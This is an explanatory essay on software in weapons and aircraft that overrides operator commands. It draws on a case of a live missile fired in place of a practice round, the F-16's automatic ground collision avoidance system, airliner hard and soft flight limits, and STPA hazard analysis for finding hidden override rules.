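# Software that overrides operator commands in weapons and aircraft, and why its rules are hard to specify and test

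## How software can override an operator's command

Many weapons and aircraft have a computer between the operator's controls and whatever those controls move or fire. Engineers often program that computer to change the operator's commands. It may fire a different missile from the one the pilot selected, or hold the nose lower than the pilot's pull on the stick calls for. An *override rule* is a rule that makes software do something other than what the operator commanded. Most override rules have a sound purpose, such as keeping a wing from stalling, but they cause problems when the people who depend on the system don't know about them or when they act in situations their designers did not anticipate.

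Leveson and Thomas (2018) give an example in their handbook on STPA, a method of hazard analysis (the systematic search, before operation, for ways a system can cause harm). Some US Navy aircraft were ferrying missiles, and one pilot followed a plan to aim at the aircraft in front and fire a dummy missile. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target. The software had a rule to fire a better-placed missile if the commanded one was in a poor position, so it fired a live missile instead. Leveson and Thomas write that apparently nobody knew the rule existed.

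### How far to trust the story

The handbook gives no date, aircraft type or unit, and does not say whether the missile hit anything. It omits references on purpose because it was written for people working on real systems. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) repeats the story in almost the same words. It has a footnote for the spacecraft accident described just before the story, but none for the story itself. *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World*, a set of Leveson's lecture slides, drops the "apparently" and says that nobody involved knew. Because all three accounts come from Leveson, they amount to one source.

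The *Software System Safety Handbook* (Alberico, Bozarth and colleagues, 1999), a guide that the US armed services paid for, gives an older and fuller account. It describes a missile system with practice missiles on one side, live missiles on the other and a radar in between that blocked part of the view. On the way to a remote site, the operator practiced tracking a willing target, then pressed the release button to simulate firing a practice missile. The radar was blocking the view of that missile's seeker, the sensor that follows the target, but the live missile had a clear view and a lock. The software deselected the practice missile, selected the live one and sent it the release command. The target's pilot saw the launch and took evasive action, but the missile kept tracking and exploded close by. The Department of Defense's *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* (2010)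 reprints the account almost unchanged.

This is probably the same event, or at least the same story, though neither Leveson nor Alberico and colleagues connect the two. The accounts differ in some details. Alberico and colleagues write of a "vehicle" and an "operator" and name no service, and the only pilot they mention is flying the target. They describe the practice under way as "slewing", which usually means swinging a launcher or turret to follow something. The vehicle may have been an aircraft, as Leveson says, or a truck.

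No public mishap report matching either version has turned up. The closest documented accident occurred on March 19, 1990, when an Air Force F-15 carrying one live Sidewinder missile and one practice round fired the live one at its own flight lead, whose aircraft got home with a badly damaged tail. Accounts differ on how this happened. Jon Hoogewind, a maintainer quoted in *Maintenance Personnel tell the story behind the photo*, says the pilot got "confused" while playing at interception. A post quoted by the pseudonymous forum user Hacker15e (2012) says the pilot accidentally switched the selection to the live missile. Neither account mentions software that swapped missiles. A Navy fighter shot down an Air Force reconnaissance jet in 1987, but that was during a NATO exercise over the Mediterranean, and the Los Angeles Times report, *Navy Missile Downs Plane*, doesn't mention a dummy missile.

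The missile case therefore illustrates how an override rule works and why it can surprise people, but it is not evidence of how often that happens.

### From trigger to missile

To fire a missile, a pilot typically selects a weapon, sets a master arm switch and squeezes the trigger. A mission computer, which combines radar, navigation and display data, detects the trigger squeeze and checks the conditions for firing. It then sends a request to the stores management system, the computer that tracks what is loaded on each weapon station. A *store* is anything that hangs from a station, whether a missile, a bomb, a fuel tank or a training round. The stores management system sends arming and release signals to a launcher, which releases the missile. The division of these tasks varies between aircraft.

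Software can change the command at each of these stages. The mission computer can block it, for example because the target is out of range, or attach it to a different target. The stores management system can route it to a different station. A rule like the one in the missile case would naturally belong in that system, although no account identifies the computer that held it. At the launcher, software may control the timing. Alberico and colleagues describe an aircraft whose engineers had replaced a hardware-controlled launcher with a software-controlled one. The specification didn't say how long to unlock the holdback, the catch that keeps the missile on its rack, so the programmer assumed a time, which was too short. The catch locked again before the missile had left, and the motor burned out while still attached to the aircraft. The aircraft had what Alberico and colleagues call "a wild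 ride" but landed safely.

The Department of Defense tells designers that a function needing two or more critical signals, such as arming and releasing an air-launched weapon, must not get all of them from one register or buffer. This rule makes it harder for a single fault to launch a weapon, but it would not have helped in the missile case, where the software sent a proper set of signals to the wrong missile. A physical break in the path would have stopped those signals. Hoogewind says that the ground crew in 1990 had loaded the live Sidewinder with its safety pins in and its umbilical (the cable between missile and aircraft) disconnected, so no computer signal could reach it. The pilot then insisted that they connect the cable and pull the pins.

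### From stick to control surface

In an aircraft with mechanical controls, rods or cables link the stick to the surfaces that steer the aircraft. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, sensors measure how far or how hard the pilot pulls the stick. A flight control computer combines that measurement with airspeed, acceleration and *angle of attack* to calculate how far each surface should move, then signals the actuators that move the surfaces. Angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and the wing stalls when that angle exceeds a critical value.

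In many designs a pull on the stick stands for a desired acceleration and not for a particular elevator angle. A much simplified version of the calculation looks like this:

elevator movement = K × (min(g_stick, g_max) − g_measured)

Here g_stick is the acceleration the pilot requests by pulling the stick, g_max is the most the software currently allows, g_measured is the aircraft's current acceleration, and K sets how strongly the elevator responds. If g_max is 7, a pilot who pulls for 5 gets 5, but one who pulls for 9 gets only 7. If the software also lowers g_max as the angle of attack rises, the same pull produces less and less acceleration, and a false reading from the angle-of-attack sensor alone can take away acceleration the pilot needs.

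The software can change the pilot's command by limiting it, by adjusting that limit according to sensor readings, or by switching to another formula. An autopilot adds a second source of commands. A diagram by Thomas in Leveson's slides shows an aircraft in which only the pilot can move the speedbrakes, flaps and landing gear, while either the pilot or the autopilot can move the elevators, ailerons and trim.

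In an aircraft without a mechanical backup, the pilot's commands can also reach the control surfaces only through the computer. Alberico and colleagues describe a fly-by-wire research aircraft with no backup hardware. The day before its first flight, while the aircraft was on the ground, a reused piece of software overwrote safety-critical values with bad data. Each flight control channel detected invalid data and reset itself, as designed, until the aircraft had no working flight controls.

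### The kinds of override

Six kinds cover most of what software does to a command:

- *Substitution*: the software carries out a different action in place of the commanded one.
- *Inhibition*: the software refuses the command and does nothing in its place.
- *Limiting*: the software carries out the command only in part.
- *Uncommanded action*: the software starts an action by itself, which may undo what the operator is doing.
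- *Mode change*: the software's internal state switches, and afterwards the same command has a different effect.
- *Default value*: the software supplies a value that the operator has not entered.

The missile case is an example of substitution, and the pull for 9 that yields 7 is an example of limiting. Three invented examples illustrate inhibition, default values and mode changes. Software inhibits a command when a drone operator presses the release button with the landing gear still down and nothing leaves the aircraft. It supplies a default value when a navigator enters a target's latitude and longitude but leaves the height blank, and the computer fills in sea level, which is a bad default if the target is on a mountain. A mode change occurs when a thumb switch that moves a camera starts stepping through a list of targets once the radar locks on to something.

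A fourth example is harder to classify. A pilot selects a type of bomb and presses release, expecting the bomb under the left wing to drop. The computer instead drops an identical bomb from the right wing to keep the aircraft better balanced. This is a substitution if the pilot commanded the release of that particular bomb, but there was no override if the command was to drop any bomb of the selected type. Few people would care which description is right when the bombs are identical, but it matters if one is a training round. The missile rule could have begun as a similarly harmless choice among identical weapons. Classifying an override rule therefore requires first determining what the operator commanded, which depends on what the controls and displays led the operator to believe.

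Whether an action was commanded can also depend on the operator's point of view. In another accident from the same handbook, a command center ordered a missile battery to fire while the battery was off the network and moving to a new site. The order waited in a buffer. When someone at the new site plugged in the network cable, the launcher immediately swung around in response to the old order, throwing off the people standing on it, who were only slightly injured. The crew saw an uncommanded action, although the launcher was responding to a genuine order from the command center that had arrived late.

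The Department of Defense has no such list of kinds, but its questions for reviewers address several of them. The department asks whether the design flags an invalid request to the operator, rather than ignoring it (an inhibition without notice) or "silently mapping" it to a correct value (a substitution). It also asks about mode changes that happen without the operator's awareness. The first question does not cover the missile case, because the operator's request there was valid.

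### Hidden and undocumented rules

According to Alberico and colleagues, the requirement was for a flexible system, and the software worked exactly as specified, including its authority to select the "best" weapon. Leveson's remark that nobody knew of the missile rule suggests nearly the opposite, that some programmer had slipped it in. The operators were thoroughly trained on the latest software versions, but the training left this feature out. The display showed that the software had substituted a live missile for a practice one, but this was easy to miss among the many other changing symbols.

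That rule was *hidden* but documented. A hidden rule is one that operators, trainers or testers do not know of, whether or not a document describes it. A quirk that every crew learns in its first week but no manual mentions is undocumented, but not hidden from the crews. A rule can also be clear to its programmer but hidden from the people who write the training course. If Leveson and the handbook do describe the same event, "nobody knew" can only mean that nobody who took part that day knew, because somebody had written the requirement.

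The code matched its specification, so the missile rule would have complied with the 1999 handbook's ban on undocumented software features, and reading the code for surprises would not have helped much. It might have helped to have someone read the specification with a ferry flight and a mixed load in mind, or to use a decision table with a separate line for "practice missile blocked, live missile clear". Alberico and colleagues conclude that training and operating procedures must tell users that the software may override their commands. They also conclude that testing must include known situations such as carrying live and practice missiles on one vehicle, which they call a common practice.

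### Why no component failed

Leveson and Thomas end their account by asking which components failed. Their intended answer is "none", which depends on how Leveson defines reliability in her textbook *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). She defines it as the probability that something will keep meeting its requirements for a given period under the intended conditions. A failure is therefore always a failure to meet some requirement. Safety is the absence of accidents, which are unplanned events that result in an unacceptable loss.

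By that standard, every part in the fuller account did its job. The release button registered the press. The software compared the two missiles and selected the one with the clear view, as required. The launcher released the missile it had a signal for, and the missile tracked its target. The operator followed approved procedures. The danger came from how these parts worked together. Leveson calls such accidents *component interaction* accidents, to distinguish them from the more familiar *component failure* accidents, in which something breaks.

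A hypothetical example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose six parts stand between the trigger and the launch, and each works 9,999 times in 10,000. All six then work together about 99.94 percent of the time. Suppose also that on a flight with a mixed load, the antenna blocks the practice missile but not the live one in one trigger pull out of ten. The live missile will then launch in almost one pull out of ten. More reliable parts would raise that figure slightly, because a broken launcher on the live side would have prevented the accident.

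Firing a live missile at a friendly aircraft is a failure in any ordinary sense, and it is fair to call it a failure of the requirement. Distinguishing that from a failure of the software to meet its requirements is not just wordplay, because a tester who compared the launch with the specification would have marked it correct. More testing of the same sort, or a more reliable computer, would not have changed the rule. Leveson has a stake in the argument because STPA, the method she promotes, is built around accidents of this type, though she does not deny that broken parts cause accidents too. Her use of the missile case also depends on the software having met its requirements, and the handbook account is better evidence that it did.

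Safe parts do not guarantee a safe system. *Engineering a Safer World* states that "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." It is not necessary because people sometimes avert an accident by departing from the procedure, which makes them unreliable in the technical sense. Leveson and Thomas explain that studying parts one at a time works only if each part acts the same alone as it does within the whole. The missile case shows why reliability is not sufficient. When both sides carry live missiles, a rule that picks the one with the clear view is just what a pilot in combat might want. But if one side carries a practice round, the same code can fire on friendly forces.

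An everyday case from their handbook has the same structure. A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars parked on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices disabled them, as designed. The cars would not start in port, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

Leveson recommends writing down limits on the whole system as well as requirements for its parts. For the missile system, one such limit might be that a command to fire a practice round must never launch a live one. No single part can guarantee that. The list of stores must distinguish live from practice rounds, the selection rule must use that distinction, and the ground crew must enter the load correctly. The limit also means that when the practice missile is blocked, pressing the button fires nothing,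 because the software may not substitute the live one.

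## Deciding whether software may override a command

A ban on launching a live missile in place of a practice one does not specify what the software should do when a pilot pulls the trigger while an antenna is in front of the selected missile. Designers can choose from at least six software responses, which vary in how much the result can differ from the command.

### Six responses to a doubtful command

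The mildest option is for the software to obey but warn the operator that something looks wrong. A mistaken warning does little harm, so this suits cases in which the operator has time to react and can undo a bad result. For a missile, the warning has to appear before the operator pulls the trigger, perhaps as a mark beside the blocked missile. The operator must also be fit to act on the warning. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains why warnings did not stop fighter pilots from flying into the ground. False alarms reduced pilots' trust, disoriented or unconscious pilots could not respond, and pilots who did respond sometimes misread the warning or flew the escape maneuver badly.

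The software can instead reject the command and display the reason. This works well when the commanded action is irreversible and doing nothing is safe, as on a ferry flight, but it is a poor choice when doing nothing is dangerous. The reason often shows the operator how to fix the problem. For example, a pilot who reads that the antenna is in the way can turn a few degrees and try again.

Limiting a command takes no time, and it suits quantities that vary smoothly, such as bank angle or thrust. It does not work for launching a missile, because a launch cannot be partial. The operator may also one day need the part of the command that the software withholds.

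A fourth response is to propose an alternative and wait for the operator's answer, as in "Left missile blocked. Fire right missile (LIVE)?" This delays the command by a second or two but gives the operator a chance to catch a grave error. The prompt protects less if it appears often, because people learn to press "yes" without reading.

When waiting even a second for the operator to respond would take too long, the software can replace the command with its own action and tell the operator it has done so. Telling the operator helps if the action can still be reversed, but after a launch it only explains what happened.

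Silent substitution makes sense when the operator would not care about the difference, as with the two identical bombs. Announcing every such choice would fill the display with messages nobody reads. But the designer must be certain that the two options are interchangeable on every flight and with every load.

A designer therefore has reason to choose a stronger response when time is short and a weaker one when an error would be irreversible. When both conditions apply, the designer has to estimate how often the software will be right.

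### Levels of automation

Engineers often describe how much authority to give software with a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978, in a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At level 1 the human does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options or recommends one. At level 5 it acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human objects in time. From level 7 up it acts without asking. At level 7 it always tells the human afterwards, at level 8 only on request, and at level 9 only if it judges that the human should know. At level 10 it also decides whether to act.

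Software that proposes an alternative and waits is at level 5 of the scale, and software that substitutes another action and announces it is at level 7. Refusing or limiting a command has no obvious place on the scale, because the scale describes how a human and a computer share a decision that nobody has made yet. An override begins after the human has decided and given a command.

The scale also describes what the computer reports, which the operator may not notice. In the missile case, the display showed the swap, so the rule counted as level 7. For an operator who missed one changed symbol among many, it was in effect level 8 or 9.

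A single automation rating for a whole aircraft also hides differences between tasks. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, stresses that designers automate specific tasks, not the aircraft itself, and that approval criteria differ with the type of task. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed rating four functions separately: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Neither the single rating nor the four separate ones cover how often the computer is right, how much harm it does when it is wrong, or whether the operator can stop it halfway.

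### The break-even condition

An override pays when

(chance it acts rightly × harm averted) > (chance it acts wrongly × harm caused)

Each time the rule acts, it acts either rightly or wrongly, so the two chances add up to one. If p is the chance that it acts rightly, A the harm it averts when right and C the harm it causes when wrong, the condition becomes p > C / (A + C).

In an invented example, a rule pulls an aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. Losing the aircraft and its crew counts as a harm of 100, and an unneeded pull-up, which spoils an attack run, counts as 2. If the rule is right 95 times in 100, the expected harm it prevents is 95 (0.95 × 100) and the expected harm it causes is 0.1 (0.05 × 2). The rule would still do more good than harm if it were right only one time in 20, because 5 is more than 1.9. The break-even point is 2/102, or about 2 percent.

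Suppose a rule for firing another missile when the selected one is blocked is right 95 times in 100. When it is right, it spares the pilot the delay of selecting again, a benefit of 2. When it is wrong, it destroys a friendly aircraft and its crew, a harm of 100. The expected benefit is 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 and the expected harm is 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the rule does more harm than good. It would have to be right more than about 98 percent of the time for the benefit to outweigh the harm.

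That answer depends on the situation. If the delay would get the pilot shot down, the harm averted is also 100, and the rule does more good than harm on average if it is right more than half the time. The 95 percent accuracy is itself an average across situations. It could combine near-perfect guesses in combat with almost no correct ones on training flights, since a pilot who selects a practice missile hardly ever wants a live one. A designer should therefore assess each situation in which the rule can act separately, and switch the rule off where it would do more harm than good on average.

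The harm an override averts must also be compared with the harm the operator would have averted alone. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) point out in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, an FAA-sponsored report on ground collision avoidance for light aircraft, that saving some aircraft is not enough if pilots would have saved more by hand. An override that passes the test is not necessarily the best choice. If there are two seconds to spare, asking the operator for consent may bring most of the benefit at a fraction of the risk.

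LeClair and colleagues borrow a related measure, the risk ratio, from systems that keep aircraft from hitting each other:

risk ratio = collisions with the system ÷ collisions without it

The numerator includes collisions the system was never designed to prevent, those that happen despite its intervention, and those it causes. Suppose ten aircraft would have crashed without the system. With it, two of them still crash, and so does another that had been in no danger. The ratio is 0.3, a large improvement, although the crew of the third aircraft would have been better off without the system.

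Regulators set different limits for those two kinds of loss. Using figures from the rules for airliner collision avoidance, LeClair and colleagues would accept a failure to clear the ground up to once in 1,000 flight hours. They would accept a false activation that creates a danger of collision only once in 10,000 hours near airports and once in 100,000 en route. They also conclude from the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which involved software meant to make the aircraft safer, that it is not enough to show that a system prevents accidents without also counting those it could cause.

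### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is the strongest case for letting software override a pilot. It is meant to prevent *controlled flight into terrain*, in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot is unaware of the danger or cannot avoid it. Pilots may lose track of which way is up, or faint from the forces of a hard turn. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 percent of F-16 deaths to such crashes and estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of them.

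FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an introduction to open-source software of this type, divides the job between a monitor that predicts a collision and a controller that flies the escape. *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, a set of slides by NASA's project manager, Skoog, shows how the F-16 version predicts a collision. The computer scans a stored map of the terrain ahead and keeps the highest point at each distance, which gives a side view of the ground. It then simulates an escape: a short delay, a roll to wings level, a pull at five times the force of gravity (5 g) and a climb. The simulation accounts for the aircraft's weight, load and available thrust.

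The FAA VAIL Project adds a buffer of a couple of hundred feet to the height of the terrain to cover map errors and computing delays. The computer acts if the simulated escape enters the buffer. Because it tests the escape as well as the present course, it can wait to intervene until the last moment when the escape would still work.

The designers ranked doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and preventing collisions, the system's purpose, third. This order determines what the software does in doubtful cases. In the FAA VAIL Project, the software shuts itself off if it cannot verify the reading that shows which way up the aircraft is, because a pull in the wrong direction could fly a healthy aircraft into the ground. The software will therefore fail to prevent some crashes that a less restrictive rule would have prevented.

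The second aim matters because pilots can switch the system off. In a NASA interview quoted in AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, Skoog said fighter pilots resisted the technology at first. In a *nuisance activation*, the system works as designed but the pilot did not need it. An *erroneous activation* comes from a fault, such as a mistake in the terrain map. For light aircraft, LeClair and colleagues aim for no more than one nuisance activation per 1,000 flight hours in cruise at least 1,000 feet above mountains, but would allow one per ten hours of continuous flight much closer to the ground.

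The F-16 researchers wanted to know when pilots would consider an automatic takeover too early, so they had pilots fly toward terrain under different conditions and pull up by hand when they reached the edge of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The result is what Lyons and colleagues call a *nuisance budget*, the time between when a takeover stops feeling premature and when the hardest possible recovery would just clear the ground.

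Earlier systems measured the margin as height above the ground. Time works better because how long an aircraft has left at a given height depends on how fast it is descending. An aircraft descending at 50 feet per second loses 75 feet in a second and a half, while one diving at 300 feet per second loses 450.

The team used the same measure to keep tests of the complete system reasonably safe. Skoog describes runs at a desert peak that the team first flew in simulation. The early flights left at least four seconds before a recovery would come too late. For selected runs that recreated accidents, the team cut this margin to three seconds, then two and finally one and a half, stopping sooner if the crew did not want to go further. Control room staff monitored the aircraft's height, speed and dive angle and could call off any run. By the end of testing in 2010, according to Air Combat Command,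 the system had made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who cared most about the absence of false alarms. The pilots also liked that the 5 g pull matched what they would have done themselves. But they had seen the system work far more often than an ordinary squadron pilot would. The researchers also note that a pilot who relies on the system may fly closer to the ground than before, a risk that the break-even condition does not include.

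Engineers on an earlier F-16 test program at first let the pilot override the recovery at any time. After flights over all kinds of terrain, they locked out the pilot's roll and yaw commands during a recovery, because a push in the wrong direction lasting only three tenths of a second could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet. The pilot could still pull harder, up to the angle-of-attack limit, and could stop the recovery with a paddle switch at the base of the stick. LeClair and colleagues likewise require a manual disconnect in light aircraft, because some erroneous activations are bound to occur.

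### Lives saved and failures to save

JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports the latest count, which comes from the manufacturer. Tal Galor, who heads Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch, credits the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since September 2014. Before the system entered service, Edwards Air Force Base published a forecast that it would probably save 10 people and 14 aircraft over the rest of the F-16's life, so by that count it has already saved more people than predicted.

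A "save" is a judgment that the pilot would otherwise have hit the ground. In some cases there is little doubt. Air Force Reserve Command describes a foreign trainee who passed out under g-forces during air-combat practice in Arizona and whose aircraft recovered by itself. The judgment is less certain when the pilot was awake but reacted late.

Searches found no public count of cases in which Auto GCAS, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, failed to save an aircraft. The FAA VAIL Project reports that F-16s have had no controlled flight into terrain in the more than eight years since the system was installed, but its page is undated, and the term excludes crashes of aircraft that had already malfunctioned. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes one such crash in South Korea, where a partial electrical failure 11 seconds after takeoff soon disabled several essential systems,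 including Auto GCAS. That crash would not count as controlled flight into terrain, even though the pilot might have wanted the system's protection after it failed.

A similar doubt applies to a Taiwanese F-16V without Auto GCAS that disappeared on a night flight in January 2026. The air force asked for faster installation, but the pilot had reported a mission computer fault that hid the aircraft's altitude and flight path, according to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*. By May the air force thought a computer failure might have caused the crash, according to Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026). Auto GCAS might not have helped, because it does not intervene when it detects that its data are unreliable.

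Although figures are missing, the case for Auto GCAS is strong, but the reasons it is strong also limit how far it applies to weapons. Pilots almost never intend to hit the ground, so the software rarely has to infer intent. It acts for a few seconds and then returns control to the pilot, and an unneeded pull-up usually does little harm. A rule that releases a live weapon has to infer what the operator wants, and no one can undo a mistaken release.

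### Limits that pilots can and cannot exceed

Auto GCAS intervenes briefly, but airliner flight controls can limit the pilot throughout a flight. The two largest manufacturers do this differently. On the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, holding the stick fully back cannot take the aircraft beyond 2.5 g with the flaps up or beyond a set angle of attack, and holding it fully sideways cannot bank the aircraft past 67 degrees. These are *hard limits*, which the pilot cannot exceed with the stick while the system is working normally. Some of them no longer apply after certain failures.

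The Boeing 777, in service since 1995, has *soft limits*, which a pilot can exceed by pushing or pulling hard enough on the controls. The control wheel pushes back past about 35 degrees of bank, and the column gets heavier as the aircraft nears a stall. Pilots can also disconnect the main flight computers with a switch.

Charles Billings, a NASA scientist, made the best-known case for human command in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991). He argues that the pilot must be in command because the pilot is responsible for a safe flight. A pilot in command must be involved, which requires being informed. Pilots must also be able to monitor the automation, so it has to behave predictably. The automation should monitor the pilot and have information about the pilot's intentions, and the pilot should know what the automation is going to do. By these principles, a hard limit needs an unusually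 good reason, because it takes authority away from a pilot who is still responsible for the flight.

Supporters of soft limits add that designers cannot foresee every emergency. They point to a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The crew pulled out at around 5 g, twice the load the aircraft was designed to meet in service. The maneuver damaged the tail, but everyone on board survived. A hard limit at 2.5 g might have prevented that recovery. But a limit on bank angle might have kept the aircraft from rolling into the dive, so the case does not clearly favor either side.

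One reply to Billings is that a hard limit can give the pilot more usable performance. An Airbus pilot who sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back at once, and the computer holds the aircraft near its safe limit. A Boeing pilot has to find that limit by feel and warning, under stress, and may stop short of it or go past. Another reply is that some pilots are in no state to command. Giving an unconscious pilot the final say protects nobody, and in the F-16 tests even alert pilots could ruin a recovery with a brief push. A pilot can also exercise command in advance by leaving Auto GCAS switched on and knowing what it will do.

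The strength of these replies depends on which quantity the software limits. Beyond the critical angle of attack a wing produces less lift, so a pilot rarely gains anything by exceeding it, and a hard limit gives up little as long as its sensors are right. False readings have led stall protection to push healthy aircraft toward the ground. A hard limit on load gives up more, because an airliner's structure must withstand 1.5 times its design limit load before it fails. A limit at 2.5 g therefore keeps the pilot from using the reserve between 2.5 g and about 3.75 g, which a pilot about to hit a mountain would use even if it bent the wings.

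Accident rates are unlikely to settle whether hard or soft limits are better, because the two manufacturers' aircraft differ in much besides their limits, and so do the airlines that fly them. A soft limit does add information to the break-even condition. Extra force on the controls is evidence that the pilot means the command, which raises the chance that giving way is right. But a frightened pilot also pulls hard, so the evidence is imperfect. For a missile launch, the nearest equivalent would be a separate, deliberate press to confirm that the pilot wants the live missile.

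## Finding the override rules in a system

A team can weigh the benefits and risks of an override rule only if it knows the rule exists. Some rules are in code reused from an older aircraft, others run inside a supplier's computer, and others are in a specification that nobody on the team has read while considering the flight conditions in which the rule would matter. Engineers normally look for such dangers through hazard analysis, but the most widely used methods are poorly suited to finding these rules because they start from failed parts, and an override rule can be dangerous when every part is working.

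### Why failure-based methods miss override rules

Bell Laboratories developed *fault tree analysis* in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. The analyst starts with an unwanted event and works backward through its causes, linking them with AND and OR, until the causes are too basic to divide further. If the event is a live missile launched at a friendly aircraft, one branch might be "trigger switch short-circuits AND master arm is on" and another "launcher fires without a signal". In *failure modes and effects analysis*, or FMEA, the analyst works forward, listing the parts, the ways each can fail, and what each failure would do to the system.

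An FMEA of missile release might well include the line "stores management system sends the release signal to the wrong station". The analyst would probably enter "software error" as the cause and "test against the specification" as the safeguard. The missile-swapping rule would pass that test. An analyst who already knew about the rule could add it to a fault tree, but neither method would prompt anyone else to look for it.

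Failure probabilities don't help analysts find override rules either. Leveson and Thomas point out that analysts can calculate the probability of a failure only if it happens at random, and software errors don't. An override rule has no failure rate because it acts every time its conditions are met.

Some specialists in the older methods accept part of this criticism. In *Modelling complexity in system safety*, Tolo and Andrews (2025) write that fault trees cannot fully capture how the parts of a complex system depend on each other. They say the method has lasted because few alternatives are practical to compute, and they propose extending fault trees instead of abandoning them.

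### Losses, hazards and the control structure

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, starts from what must not happen, whether or not anything breaks. The analyst first lists *losses*, which are outcomes the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. The next list is of *hazards*, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst surroundings. For an aircraft carrying both live and practice missiles, a short version might be:

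- Loss 1: death or injury of friendly people
- Loss 2: loss of a friendly aircraft
- Loss 3: loss of the mission
- Hazard A: a live missile leaves the aircraft when the crew has not commanded a live launch (losses 1 and 2)
- Hazard B: no missile leaves the aircraft when the crew has commanded a live launch (losses 1, 2 and 3)

Leveson and Thomas advise against words such as "unintended" in a hazard because they are ambiguous. "Unintended launch" would not specify whether the pilot's or the programmer's intention counts, and the missile case depends on that distinction. Hazard A refers to the crew's command instead. Reversing the hazard gives a *constraint*, STPA's name for a limit on the whole system: a live missile must not leave the aircraft unless the crew has commanded a live launch.

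The second step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. Here the ground crew enters the load, and the pilot's commands pass through the mission computer and the stores management system to the launcher. In the other direction, each missile reports whether its seeker has locked on, and the display shows the pilot which missile is selected.

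Every controller in the diagram, human or computer, also has a *process model*, the information it uses to represent what it controls. The pilot believes that the practice missile is selected and will launch. The computer has stored that the practice missile's view is blocked, the other missile has a lock, and someone has requested a launch. Comparing the two models before any code is written raises questions such as whether the computer's model records that one missile is live.

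Leveson and Thomas stress that a controller may disregard a command, sometimes for good reason, even if the diagram shows an arrow for it. The analyst therefore cannot assume that a release command reaches the missile the pilot chose.

### Unsafe control actions

In the third step, the analyst looks for situations in which each command in the diagram would create a hazard. In STPA, these are *unsafe control actions*, and there are four types. The table applies these types to the signals that the stores management system sends to the launcher.

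| Type | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not giving the command | It sends no release signal when the pilot has selected a live missile and pulled the trigger against an attacker. | B |
| Giving the command | It sends a release signal to a live missile when the pilot has selected a practice missile. | A |
| Giving it too early, too late or out of order | It sends a release signal after the pilot has let go of the trigger and a friendly aircraft has crossed in front. | A |
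| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | It stops holding the catch open before the missile has left the rack. | B |

Each entry needs a context, usually a clause beginning with "when", because a release signal is unsafe only in some situations. The second row describes the missile case, and an analyst could write it without knowing that the swapping rule existed.

That row is much easier to write after hearing the story, though, and an analyst who never thought about practice missiles would leave it out. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) presents a method that depends less on inspiration. The analyst breaks the context into variables and lists their combinations, partly with software. Suppose the variables are whether the selected missile is live or practice, whether its view is clear or blocked, and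 the same two facts about the other missile. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, including a blocked practice missile beside a live one with a clear view. The analyst still has to choose the variables, and a list without "live or practice" would never produce that combination.

### From a causal scenario to a requirement

The fourth step explains how each unsafe control action could come about, and also how a correct command could go wrong on its way. The missile rule fits either description, depending on how the analyst draws the diagram. If the stores management system is a controller, it gives an unsafe command because its selection logic is flawed. If it is merely part of the path between the pilot and the missile, it carries out the pilot's command improperly. Leveson and Thomas list an "incorrect priority scheme" among the possible causes of improper execution, which describes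 the missile rule well. Both routes lead to the same scenario:

*The pilot selects the practice missile and pulls the trigger with a friendly aircraft ahead. An antenna blocks the practice missile's view. The stores management system ranks the missiles by their view of the target, without regard to which are live, and releases the live one. The pilot has given one command and the software has carried out a different action.*

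Leveson and Thomas warn against replacing such scenarios with a list of single causes, such as "blocked view", because it is easy to overlook how causes combine. An antenna in the way is harmless by itself, and so is a mixed load. The scenario leads to a requirement that would have prevented the launch:

*When the pilot has selected a practice missile, the stores management system shall not send an arming or release signal to any station holding a live missile. If it cannot release the selected missile, it shall release nothing and show the pilot why.*

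The same row of the table leads to other scenarios. For instance, the ground crew might enter a live missile into the computer as a practice one, and the new requirement would then protect nobody. That scenario needs its own requirement, perhaps that the computer check the entered load against an identity code from each missile.

If the team does this work early, there may be no swapping rule to find, and the requirement prevents anyone from adding one. If the software already exists, the team can use the table to ask the designers under what conditions the station that receives the release signal can differ from the one the pilot selected. The designers can search the code for an answer. If they say the two can never differ, the team should ask to see the evidence.

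### Behavior added during design

STPA looks for dangerous behavior from the top down. Software standards offer another way to find override rules, by tracing each behavior back to the requirement it came from. DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011, is the main software standard for civil aircraft. Military programs follow it only where their contracts or airworthiness authorities require it. Under DO-178C, developers turn system requirements into high-level software requirements, then into more detailed low-level ones, and finally into code. For more critical software, they must record links in both directions between each step and the next.

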